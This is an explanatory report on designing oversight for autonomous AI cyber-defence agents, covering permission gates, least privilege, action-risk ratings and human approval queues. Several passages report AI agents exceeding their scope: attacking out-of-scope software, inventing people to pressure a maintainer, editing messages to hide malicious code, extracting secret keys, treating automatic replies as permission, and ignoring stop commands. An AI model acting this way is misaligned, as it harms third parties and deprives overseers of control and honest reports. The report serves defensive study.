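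The agent can allow for forgery when it weighs the evidence. Suppose that in 5% of cases without a theft, someone has forged the connection record to provoke a shutdown. The record then appears in about 6% of those cases instead of 1%, its likelihood ratio falls from 40 to just under 7, and the probability of theft is about 25%. That is almost exactly the threshold, so the agent should look for a second source before it acts. However, nobody knows the real rate of forgery, and it is likely to rise once attackers learn that forging records works.

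### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The most damaging known error by a security tool occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its endpoint tool. No attacker or AI agent was involved. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

Part of Falcon ran with very high privileges in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault stops the whole computer and not just one program. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the update contained new detection rules that referred to a 21st input value, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. A checking program wrongly approved the rules, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have used.

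CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it sent this kind of detection data to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

A defensive agent could fail in much the same way. Its behaviour can change when its maker replaces the model, edits the instructions or updates a list of threats, even if the program stays the same. It could also block its own repair, for example by disabling the accounts of the administrators needed to undo its mistakes. But Falcon's fault crashed every computer that loaded the rules, whereas a language model might react to the same update differently on different computers. The more often the agents err together, the less damage this variety would prevent.

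### Why shared faults matter

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 computers, and each computer's agent has a 0.1% chance of isolating it by mistake on any given day. If the errors are independent, the organisation loses about ten computers a day, and more than 20 on only about one day in 600. If all the errors share one cause, such as a faulty update, nothing happens on most days, but about once in 1,000 days the agents isolate all 10,000 computers.

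Suppose an agent wrongly isolates an average of ten computers a day on a network of 10,000. This average could come from independent errors affecting about ten computers each day, or from a shared fault that isolates all 10,000 once in 1,000 days. The consequences are very different. A help desk that can reconnect 50 computers a day can easily handle ten, but would need 200 days to reconnect 10,000. A shared fault can also disable a system and its backup together. If two payment servers back each other up, independent errors isolate both on the same day about once in a million days, while a shared fault does so once in 1,000.

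Most real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. With n computers, an error probability of p for each and a correlation of ρ between the errors on any two of them, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

For the 10,000 computers, this is about 3 if ρ is zero. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 32, because each computer's error is weakly linked to those of the 9,999 others. A pilot on 20 computers would almost certainly not reveal a correlation that small.

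The agents' faults are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the agents may share a model, instructions, updates and sources of telemetry. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested shared many of their misses, although they organised their work differently. Planted text that hijacks one copy of an agent will probably also hijack other copies that read it.

### Agents that exceed their scope

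An agent may also break its owner's limits when no attacker is involved and it understands the goal. The clearest evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of how well seven models could break into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

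Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI discovered the activity only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

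AISI attributes the behaviour to a combination of causes. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also given the agents open internet access to download tools. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, therefore found the result "entirely unsurprising". His criticism of the test's design is fair, but some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

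AISI then studied the behaviour by using language models to simulate the whole environment, so that no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again without the filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

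Clearer instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's safety report on Astra gives separate figures from AISI's tests, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, presumably because the two figures cover different sets of scenarios. The drop suggests that much of the problem was ambiguity, which an owner can reduce by writing better instructions. But Astra still attacked out-of-scope targets in two runs, so instructions alone are not a reliable barrier.

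Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In other runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI later cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation.

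These percentages do not predict how often a defensive agent would exceed its scope. AISI told the agents to break into networks, set them very hard tasks and removed protections that ordinary customers have. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may be more careful when it believes they are real. A defensive agent also normally has no reason to attack a software project.

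However, the underlying problem could easily occur in defence. Suppose the agent traces the accountant's customer records to a computer outside the company and finds a way to sign in. Deleting the stolen copies would serve its goal of protecting the data, but breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in many countries, and the computer may belong to another victim. A defensive agent also starts with much wider legitimate access than AISI's agents had, so it can exceed its scope without breaking into anything.

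Evidence from ordinary work is more relevant here. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. In another, it set up a recurring helper with far more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions.

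Both actions would be tempting shortcuts in a security investigation. At the same rate, an agent that handled 10,100 alerts a day would produce about six such cases daily. This figure is only illustrative because alerts are not programming tasks and the monitor can both miss real cases and flag harmless ones. Still, a rate that seems negligible for one user may matter for an agent that works all day with a SOC's privileges.

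An agent may also keep going after its owner tells it to stop. Il Foglio describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent in February 2026 to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval. Instead, it erased hundreds of emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she shut it down at her computer. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go out of control.

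### The cost of too little privilege

Restricting an agent's privileges also carries risk. If an agent has to wait for a person before it can isolate a laptop, the attacker can use that time. Rik Ferguson, who warned that a wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack, also told Professional Security that SOCs working at human speed will struggle against attacks at machine speed.

AISI's later tests of attacking models support part of this argument. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network with strong protections in every completed run. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. The network had automated endpoint protection, but no SOC and no human or AI incident responders.

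The result shows that prevention is not enough and that attacks of this kind are cheap to repeat. It is weaker evidence about how much freedom a defensive agent needs. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for a person to approve a containment action, if something detects the intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded by advising organisations to act rapidly and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

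The threshold rule can be used to estimate the cost of withholding a permission. Suppose isolating the accountant's laptop costs £200 and would prevent 80% of the £500,000 loss if done immediately, but only 20% by the time a person approves it. With a 5% probability of theft, the delay costs an average of 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) × £500,000, or £15,000. At 20 such decisions a year, withholding the permission costs about £300,000.

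Letting the agent isolate any computer may cost more. If it wrongly isolates an average of ten of the organisation's 10,000 computers a day, at £200 each, the errors cost £730,000 a year. A limit of 50 isolations a day would still allow the 20 useful ones. If all the errors came from a single fault that occasionally affected every computer at once, the agent would stop at 50 instead of isolating all 10,000, and the errors would cost less than £4,000 a year. If the errors were independent, the limit would save almost nothing, because the agent would rarely reach 50 in a day. The organisation would then have to make the agent more accurate or restrict which computers it can isolate.

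## Setting and enforcing action permissions

A company can set different rules for different actions, letting an agent isolate some computers on its own, for example, but requiring a person's approval for others. A permission gate applies these rules to each request. The agent reads telemetry and sends requests, but it needs no standing power to change anything because the gate grants it the power to act for one action at a time.

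### One request through the gate

Suppose the stolen account has connected to the payment server. The agent estimates a 67% probability of theft and asks to isolate the server for 30 minutes. The request goes through ten steps:

1. Identity. The gate checks which agent sent the request. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. This stops impostors, but a hijacked agent still passes because its keys are genuine.
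2. Target. The gate looks up the server in the company's inventory instead of relying on the agent's description. The inventory shows that the machine handles payments, who owns it and which server backs it up.
3. Evidence. The request points to the raw records behind the 67% estimate. The gate checks that they exist, are recent and come from at least two sources. It cannot tell whether a record is forged, so it should not accept a high probability in place of a second source.
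4. Action class. The gate finds the rule for isolating a production server, meaning one in live use. The rule classifies the action as reversible with a wide blast radius, and sets the probability above which it is worth its cost, here 25%.
5. Limits. The gate counts the isolations already in force and checks that the backup server is working and no payroll run is due.
6. Decision. This company wants a person to approve the isolation of a payment server, so the gate escalates the request to a duty manager, who agrees. A request to isolate the accountant's laptop would have gone straight through.
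7. Credential. The gate issues a credential that permits one action on one server and expires after five minutes.
8. Execution. Ordinary software uses the credential to send a fixed command to the network equipment. The command leaves a management connection open so that staff can still reach the server.
9. Check of the effect. Sensors outside the agent's control confirm that the server has lost its other connections and that the backup server is taking payments. If payments have stopped, the gate alerts the duty manager, who can reverse the isolation.
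10. Expiry. After 30 minutes the gate reconnects the server, unless someone has renewed the isolation.

Letting isolation expire automatically limits the damage if it was a mistake, but it also reconnects an intruder who is still there. The default should depend on which error costs less. Isolating a clean workstation costs about £200, so a workstation can stay isolated until a check clears it. For the payment server, the gate could request fresh evidence after 20 minutes and leave the duty manager time to decide.

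Stealing the short-lived credential is much less useful to an attacker than stealing a permanent administrator password, which is valid all year and may work on every server. If the company isolates servers 20 times a year and each credential lasts five minutes, there is a valid credential to steal for only 100 minutes a year, or about 0.02% of the time. However, anyone who controls the gate can issue credentials at will, so the gate needs stronger protection than the agents.

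An attacker may also try to disable the gate first. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. This suits most business software, but a defensive agent that stops whenever the gate is down cannot contain the attacker who brought it down. The company could run a second gate that permits only a few low-impact actions, such as isolating workstations.

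A company can write the gate's rules as code. The blog post *Autonomous defense without autonomous risk* (2026) gives a short example in which the gate allows nothing by default. The gate lets the agent replace a low-privilege secret, such as a password that only one service uses, if the owner has been told and the change is reversible. Deletions and changes to production systems require approval, and the gate blocks anything with a large blast radius.

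Rules can conflict even in this short example. Replacing a low-privilege secret on a production system matches both the rule that allows the action and the rule that requires approval, so the designer has to specify which takes precedence. The stricter rule is the safer choice. The rules also depend on facts such as whether a rollback is available. If the agent supplies those facts, a hijacked model can get an action approved by describing it falsely, so the gate has to get the facts from the company's own records.

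### Why the gate must be outside the model

A company could instead write its limits into the model's instructions. Clearer instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks, but planted text can still override them, so instructions alone are too weak to protect a payment server. DIGIT reports interim NCSC advice that critical instructions may need repeating and that organisations should not rely on prompting alone.

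A gate built from ordinary software avoids this problem if it never interprets free text. It receives an action from a fixed list, a reference number for the target and pointers to evidence, so an order planted in a log cannot change its rules. The same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Staff can also check every case the rules cover, whereas they could not check every text a language model might read. For example, six actions, four classes of machine, three levels of evidence and two business periods give 144 cases.

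The gate protects the company only if the agent has no other way to act. If the agent's computer stores an old firewall password for emergencies, the agent may find and use it, much as Astra extracted a secret key from a running service in one of OpenAI's programming tests. The firewall should therefore accept only credentials that the gate has issued. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC also wants every agent to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which resources it can contact.

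The gate must also check who started the task. ASD's ACSC describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on every computer and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. A gate that checked the insider's permissions would treat the patch and the deletion as separate requests and refuse the deletion.

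Some designs use a second AI model as a check. ASD's ACSC suggests having another agent compare new tasks with policy, and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. These checks can catch some errors, but agents that share a model often make the same mistakes, as the triage tests by Tsegai and colleagues showed. A second model should therefore be able to block actions that the gate's rules allow, but never to override the rules' prohibitions.

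A gate outside the model cannot correct a wrong conclusion by the agent. If the agent wrongly classifies a workstation as compromised and the records look genuine, the gate will approve isolating it. The company therefore also has to limit the damage an approved mistake can do.

### Least privilege, duration and ownership

The joint guidance is often called the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of the five countries whose agencies wrote it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance's release on 1 May. It is advisory, but companies can check a design against its detailed list.

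The central principle in setting action permissions is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. ASD's ACSC recommends limiting access to specific resources, operations and time periods, and forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. It also recommends separate roles, so that an agent that reads data cannot also act on it. In one of its examples, an organisation checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits all of those permissions.

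Least privilege is harder to apply to a defensive agent than to a procurement agent. An intruder could appear on any of a company's 10,000 computers, so over a year the agent may need permission to isolate any of them. At any given moment, though, it needs to isolate only the machines involved in the current incident, so the gate can grant access to one machine at a time.

ASD's ACSC recommends replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is finished, and checking authorisation again for every request. In another of its examples, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at startup. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling tool uses those old approvals to reach account-management functions, then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. A defensive agent has the same weakness if an approval to isolate a server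 at 2 a.m. is still valid at noon.

The guidance also says that a company's policies should define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the roles that the NCSC wants organisations to assign before deployment include who approves the agent's access, who monitors it and who reviews incidents. A defensive agent complicates this because it acts on systems that belong to other departments. If the security team's agent wrongly isolates the payment server, the finance department loses the payments. A workable division is for the server's owner to set the conditions for isolating it and for the security team to answer for any action outside them.

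In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, argues that the law should hold operators liable for negligent deployment if they give an agent powerful credentials and too little supervision. Even if the law does not, a company that could not produce a named owner and a record of each permission grant would be in a weak position after an accident.

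ASD's ACSC says that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which fits autonomous defence badly. Isolating a payment server is neither, so under a strict reading the agent could only investigate and recommend. Yet the same guidance describes how to handle high-impact actions, with prior human approval and credentials issued just in time. The two passages are compatible if the agent can only request a high-impact action and a person decides whether to allow it. They leave little room for Kott's vehicle, which may be unable to reach anyone for approval.

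### The NCSC's method for rating actions

The gate needs to know which actions are low-risk. In its September 2026 post, the NCSC proposed a method for estimating this. According to Martin, it rates a defensive action on five factors: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Martin names the factors without defining them, but they can be read as five questions about isolating the payment server:

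- Reach. How many systems and people would the action affect? Isolation changes one server, but everyone who pays or gets paid through it would notice.
- Impact. How badly would it affect them? Payments would stop if the backup server failed to take over.
- Criticality. How important is the affected service to the organisation? For most companies, payments matter more than a shared printer.
- Predictability. How confident can the company be about the effects? An undocumented payment job makes them hard to predict.
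- Reversibility. How quickly and completely can staff undo the action? They can reconnect the server in minutes but may not be able to repair a missed deadline.

Reach, impact, criticality and reversibility help to estimate C, the cost of an action in the threshold rule for choosing a response. Predictability measures how far that estimate could be wrong. If isolating a server might cost between £20,000 and £200,000, it deserves more caution than an action that reliably costs £100,000, even though the midpoint of that range is similar.

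A company could let an action's worst score on the five factors determine its class, or require approval whenever an action is both irreversible and important. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because good scores could offset a bad one. For example, deleting the only copy of a customer database cannot be undone, but it might score well on reach, because it affects one system, and on predictability, because the result is known.

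Chismon argues for automating the lowest-risk actions first, partly because automation could break live systems. He adds that attackers' tools get a clear signal of success, such as a working exploit, but defensive work often does not, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin quotes his remark that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that takes down the same systems, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Starting with actions that can do little harm avoids most of this problem, and Chismon gives the example of having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts.

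The weakness of this argument is that the safest actions often stop no intrusions. Writing a summary is safe because it cannot interrupt a payment, but it does nothing to contain a thief. In the earlier calculation, isolating the accountant's laptop without waiting for a person saved an average of £15,000 per decision. Ranking actions only by risk could put this action behind many that save very little.

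An older method, in Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018), sorts responses by both their benefit and how much the organisation might regret them. In the threshold rule's terms, benefit is roughly the loss an action is expected to prevent, and regret is roughly C. Removing confirmed malware has high benefit and low regret, and antivirus products have done it automatically for decades. Installing patches has high benefit but also high regret, so it needs oversight. If the threat is uncertain and the response disruptive, the laboratory advises more investigation.

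The laboratory considers actions with low benefit and low regret the best place to add automation. One example is blocking a suspicious internet address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted. Software can check the traffic logs before it acts, and if the logs are complete, the block is unlikely to interrupt existing work, even if the suspicion is wrong.

However, one of the laboratory's examples shows how an attacker can make a low-regret action harmful. The laboratory classes locking an account after repeated failed sign-ins as low-regret, although attackers can trigger such lockouts deliberately. Locking one account does little harm, but an attacker could lock every administrator's account just before an intrusion. A rating should therefore cover the harm an attacker could do by triggering the action many times, as well as the harm from a single mistake.

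Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that organisations should approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with clear owners, checks by ordinary software and tested rollback. Changes with a broad or uncertain effect would still need a person's approval. This turns a risk rating into rules that a gate can apply. ITPro reports Chismon saying that the harder problem is to prove that an action rated low-risk really is. In October the NCSC introduced an AI chapter in its book of research problems, apparently the research agenda he had promised.

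### A permission table for six actions

The table applies these ideas to the accountant's company. Each time limit is how long access or an effect lasts before the gate ends or reviews it. The credential for each change would still expire within minutes. The limits are illustrative, and a hospital or power station would need different ones.

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Time limit | Default decision |
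|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a log | Changes nothing, but nobody can recall leaked data | Privacy of the people in the log; speed of the log store | Access ends after one hour | Allow |
| Block a domain | High: staff remove the block | Everyone who uses the domain | Block ends after 24 hours | Allow if nobody has used the domain in 90 days; otherwise escalate |
| Isolate a workstation | High if the management connection works | Usually one person | Review after four hours | Allow within the hourly cap |
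| Disable an administrator account | Medium: needs another administrator, and interrupted jobs may not restart | Every system and job that relies on the account | Review after 30 minutes | Escalate; refuse if too few administrators would remain |
| Patch a production server | Medium: needs a tested saved copy, and may lose recent data | The server and every service that depends on it | Confirm or roll back within two hours | Escalate |
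| Delete a file | None without a backup | One file, or every program that needs it | No limit can undo it | Refuse; offer quarantine |

Instead of deleting a file it suspects is malware, the agent can move it to quarantine for 30 days, where no program can run it. This contains malware about as well as deletion does and preserves evidence for the investigation. If the file turns out to be part of the payroll program, staff can restore it. Whenever a reversible action does nearly the same job as an irreversible one, the architecture should not include the irreversible one.

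Disabling an administrator's account is much riskier than disabling an ordinary user's. Every minute of delay is dangerous if an intruder is using the account, but if the alert is false, the agent may lock out the person who would correct the mistake. Ending the administrator's open sessions and requiring a new sign-in would often be a better first step. This removes an intruder who has stolen only a session, but one who has the password and can pass any other sign-in checks can sign back in.

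A rollback restores a setting but may not undo the effects of having changed it. Re-enabling an account at 3 a.m. does not rerun the payment job that failed at 2:30. Rolling back a patch on a server brings back the flaw that the patch fixed, possibly while an attacker is trying to exploit it. The gate therefore needs a planned next step for each rollback, such as limiting who can connect to the unpatched server.

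The same action can belong to different classes on different machines. A few workstations may run scheduled jobs that other departments need, or control machines in a factory. If the inventory does not record this, the gate will let the agent isolate them as readily as any other workstation. Before requesting isolation, an agent could check for regular connections from other machines and escalate if it finds any.

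Log queries change nothing, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent could use them to read customer records. A company that grants unlimited queries gives up an important part of least privilege. The agent should have access only to logs relevant to the incident, and only while it is investigating.

### Caps on the number of actions

An hourly cap on isolations slows the damage from a shared fault but doesn't limit the total. Suppose the gate permits ten isolations an hour, and a faulty update makes the agents ask to isolate every computer. If the fault starts on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the agents will have isolated 600 computers. The gate therefore also needs a cap on how many computers can be isolated at once, such as the 50 that the help desk can reconnect in a day.

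The gate must count requests from all agents together. If it only limited each of 10,000 agents to isolating its own computer once a day, the agents could together take the whole company offline without any of them exceeding its limit.

Attackers can exploit caps too. An intruder might provoke false alarms on ten unimportant laptops to use up the hourly allowance, then attack the payment server. A fast-spreading infection could also justify far more than ten isolations. When agents reach the cap, the gate should therefore refer further requests to a person rather than simply refuse them. It could also reserve part of the allowance for important machines or for cases with evidence from several sources, so that some protection remains available while the person decides whether the company faces a real outbreak or a faulty agent.

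### Protected assets

Some systems should have stricter rules regardless of the evidence. A protected-asset list might include the identity servers, the backups, the logs, the gate itself and at least two emergency administrator accounts. Losing any of these could prevent staff from correcting other mistakes. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review every request to delete them.

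The list has to cover the systems that protected assets depend on. If the payment server looks up addresses through a small, unlisted name server, isolating that name server stops payments just as isolating the payment server would. The designer has to trace these dependencies and add them to the list.

A longer list of protected systems also gives intruders more places to hide. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack identity services, which shows that intruders already value some of these systems highly. An agent that may not touch an identity server can do little about an intruder who controls it. A protected system therefore needs better monitoring and a person who can respond quickly.

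### Harmless actions that do damage together

A gate that evaluates each request separately can approve actions that are safe individually but disastrous in combination. Suppose two payment servers back each other up. Isolating one might cost £1,000 in checks and lost capacity, because the other takes over. Isolating both stops payments and costs £100,000, but a gate that added up the individual costs would estimate only £2,000. Disabling administrator accounts poses the same problem, because the company can manage without any one of them but not without all of them.

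Combinations of permitted actions can also leak data. An agent may need to read a customer database during an investigation, and it may routinely send files to an outside malware-analysis service. An agent that does both could send the database to that service. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain tools in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major problems.

Banning dangerous combinations one by one is impractical. With 100 possible actions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. It is easier to state what must remain true afterwards. Let A be the set of actions already in force. The gate approves a new action a only if every such condition would still hold with both A and a in effect. The conditions might be:

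- At least one payment server can process payments.
- At least two administrators can sign in.
- An agent that has read customer records cannot send files outside the company until its session ends.

The third condition depends on what the agent has already done, so the gate has to keep a history of each session as well as a list of current isolations. It must also track data passed between agents. Otherwise an agent that has read the database could give the records to a second agent that is still allowed to send files.

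The gate can also wrongly approve requests that arrive together. Suppose a service runs on two payment servers, and two agents each ask to isolate a different one at the same moment. The gate checks the first request and finds the second server working, then checks the second request and finds the first server still working. It approves both, and payments stop. To prevent this, the gate should process requests that affect the same service one at a time and treat a server as isolated once it approves the request, even before the command reaches the server.

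These checks also depend on an accurate map of the company's systems. If both payment servers use a database missing from the map, the gate cannot detect that isolating the database would break the condition that one server must keep working. The company can reduce this risk by measuring the condition directly, for example by sending a small test payment after each isolation and reversing the isolation if the payment fails.

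## Where humans approve, supervise and stop the agent

When the permission gate escalates a request to isolate the payment server, the duty manager may have only a few minutes in the middle of the night to decide, using evidence that an AI model selected. The manager's judgement helps only if it comes in time and does more than repeat the agent's conclusion.

### Choosing a level of autonomy

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents, ahead of formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls.

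The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, they monitor the agent and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews what it does. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight alongside technical controls.

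A single defensive agent can work under all three arrangements. The accountant's company might let it search logs unsupervised, isolate a laptop while an analyst monitors, and isolate the payment server only with approval. Setting the arrangement for each class of action makes more sense than using one for the whole agent, because a single setting would be either too slow for laptops or too loose for servers.

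The NCSC also suggests running agents only in office hours at first, when more people are available, and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is awkward for cyber defence because the intruder in the example signs in at 2 a.m., when the agent would be most useful and the company has the fewest people to supervise it.

### Six oversight points

People can intervene at six points, from before the agent starts to after it has finished. Each point needs a time limit and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. The times below are examples.

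1. Setting goals and limits. The owner of each service decides what the agent may do to it and what an outage would cost. The owner should see how the proposed limits would have worked on past incidents, including how many machines the agent would have isolated. This can take days. If the owner does not answer, the agent gets no permission to change that service.
2. Approval before an action. The approver needs to see the target, the evidence for and against an intrusion, the likely cost of acting and of waiting, and how to undo the action. If the duty manager does not answer within five minutes, the request goes to a deputy. If the deputy does not answer either, the agent can take a smaller step that it already has permission for, such as ending the suspicious session.
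3. Veto window. The agent announces an action and carries it out after, say, 60 seconds unless someone cancels it. The analyst needs a short message with the action, the reason and a cancel button. Silence counts as consent, so this suits reversible actions for which delay costs more than a mistake. If nobody is on duty, the window delays containment without adding any oversight.
4. Supervision during execution. An analyst watches the effects and can pause the rest of a plan. ASD's ACSC recommends live monitoring and interruption, but warns that agents can work faster than people can follow. The display should therefore show totals, such as the number of isolated machines and failed payments, as well as individual steps. If payments stop and nobody acknowledges the alarm within two minutes, the gate should pause all further high-impact actions.
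5. Review afterwards. By the next working day, a reviewer compares the full record with what the investigation found. ASD's ACSC suggests giving priority to cases in which a guardrail stopped the agent or a person refused an action. If nobody reviews an action in time, the agent should lose permission to repeat it without approval.
6. Emergency stop. The person needs a clear sign that something is wrong and a control that works within seconds. Nobody may be there to use it, so the gate's caps on isolations have to limit the damage in the meantime.

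Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot replace human approval, supervision and the ability to stop it. After the incidents in AI evaluations, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

### How approval requests queue

Suppose an analyst takes an average of 3 minutes to handle a request, and so can handle μ = 20 an hour. Requests arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour. In the simplest standard queue, where handling times also vary randomly, the average time from request to decision is

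1/(μ − λ) hours

At 10 requests an hour, the average request takes 6 minutes, half of it spent waiting. At 18 an hour it takes 30 minutes, and at 19 it takes 60. At 20 an hour the queue grows without limit, even though the analyst could in theory keep up.

An analyst who handles 10 requests an hour is free half the time. That spare time keeps the wait short, though it may look wasteful to a manager. At 10 requests an hour, fewer than 1% of decisions take longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, compared with about 38% at 18 an hour.

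At 18 requests an hour, a second analyst sharing the queue would cut the average time a request takes from 30 minutes to just under 4. The company could get a similar improvement without hiring anyone if half the requests were decided automatically at the gate. The remaining 9 an hour would take an average of 5.5 minutes each.

Real queues are usually worse than this model, because one intrusion can trigger many requests at once. If 40 arrive in an hour, 20 are still waiting at the end, and the last will wait another hour. An attacker could deliberately cause such a surge to delay an urgent request. The gate should therefore order requests by how much harm each minute of delay could do, and combine requests from the same incident into one decision. Combining them is also risky, because one careless click could then approve 15 isolations.

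### When a person's judgement is worth the wait

The threshold rule can show whether to ask. As before, an uncontained intrusion costs L = £500,000, isolation prevents 80% of the loss if it happens at once, and every minute of delay reduces this by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that the analyst rejects 80% of mistaken requests but wrongly rejects 10% of justified ones. If p is the probability that the intrusion is real and C the cost of isolation, then

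gain from asking = C × [0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p]

loss from asking = pL × [0.8 − 0.9e′]

The gain is the average cost of the isolations that the analyst prevents. The loss depends on e′, the fraction of the damage that isolation still prevents when approval arrives. This fraction is 0.68 after 6 minutes and 0.20 after 30.

| Request | Gain from asking | Loss if the answer takes 6 minutes | Loss if it takes 30 minutes |
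|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop (C = £200, p = 5%) | £150 | £4,700 | £15,500 |
| Isolate the payment server (C = £100,000, p = 30%) | £59,000 | £28,000 | £93,000 |
| Isolate the payment server (C = £100,000, p = 67%) | £33,000 | £63,000 | £208,000 |

Asking the analyst about the laptop is never worthwhile. Even if the answer were instant, asking would lose an average of £2,000, because the analyst would sometimes refuse a justified request. For the payment server at 30%, asking is worthwhile if the answer arrives within about 17 minutes, so a rule that is right on a quiet night can be wrong when analysts are busy.

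At 67%, asking the manager for approval is worthwhile only if the answer comes in about a minute. A company that requires approval anyway and gets it in 6 minutes loses about £30,000 per request on average. Requiring approval could still be reasonable if nobody is sure what an outage would cost. If an outage cost £200,000 instead of £100,000, the gain and the loss would be almost equal. The manager may also know something that isn't in the company's records, such as a large payment due that night.

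These results depend heavily on how good people are at spotting the agent's mistakes.

### How well analysts check an agent's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds: people follow incorrect advice, or they miss problems that the system did not flag. People can also rely too little on a useful system, often because false alarms have led them to ignore it.

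The best evidence on security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent and a short explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with those it had classified as malicious first, but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

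The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some. Each queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. He also told the analysts who saw the verdicts to expect 20% of "malicious" verdicts and 5% of "not malicious" ones to be wrong.

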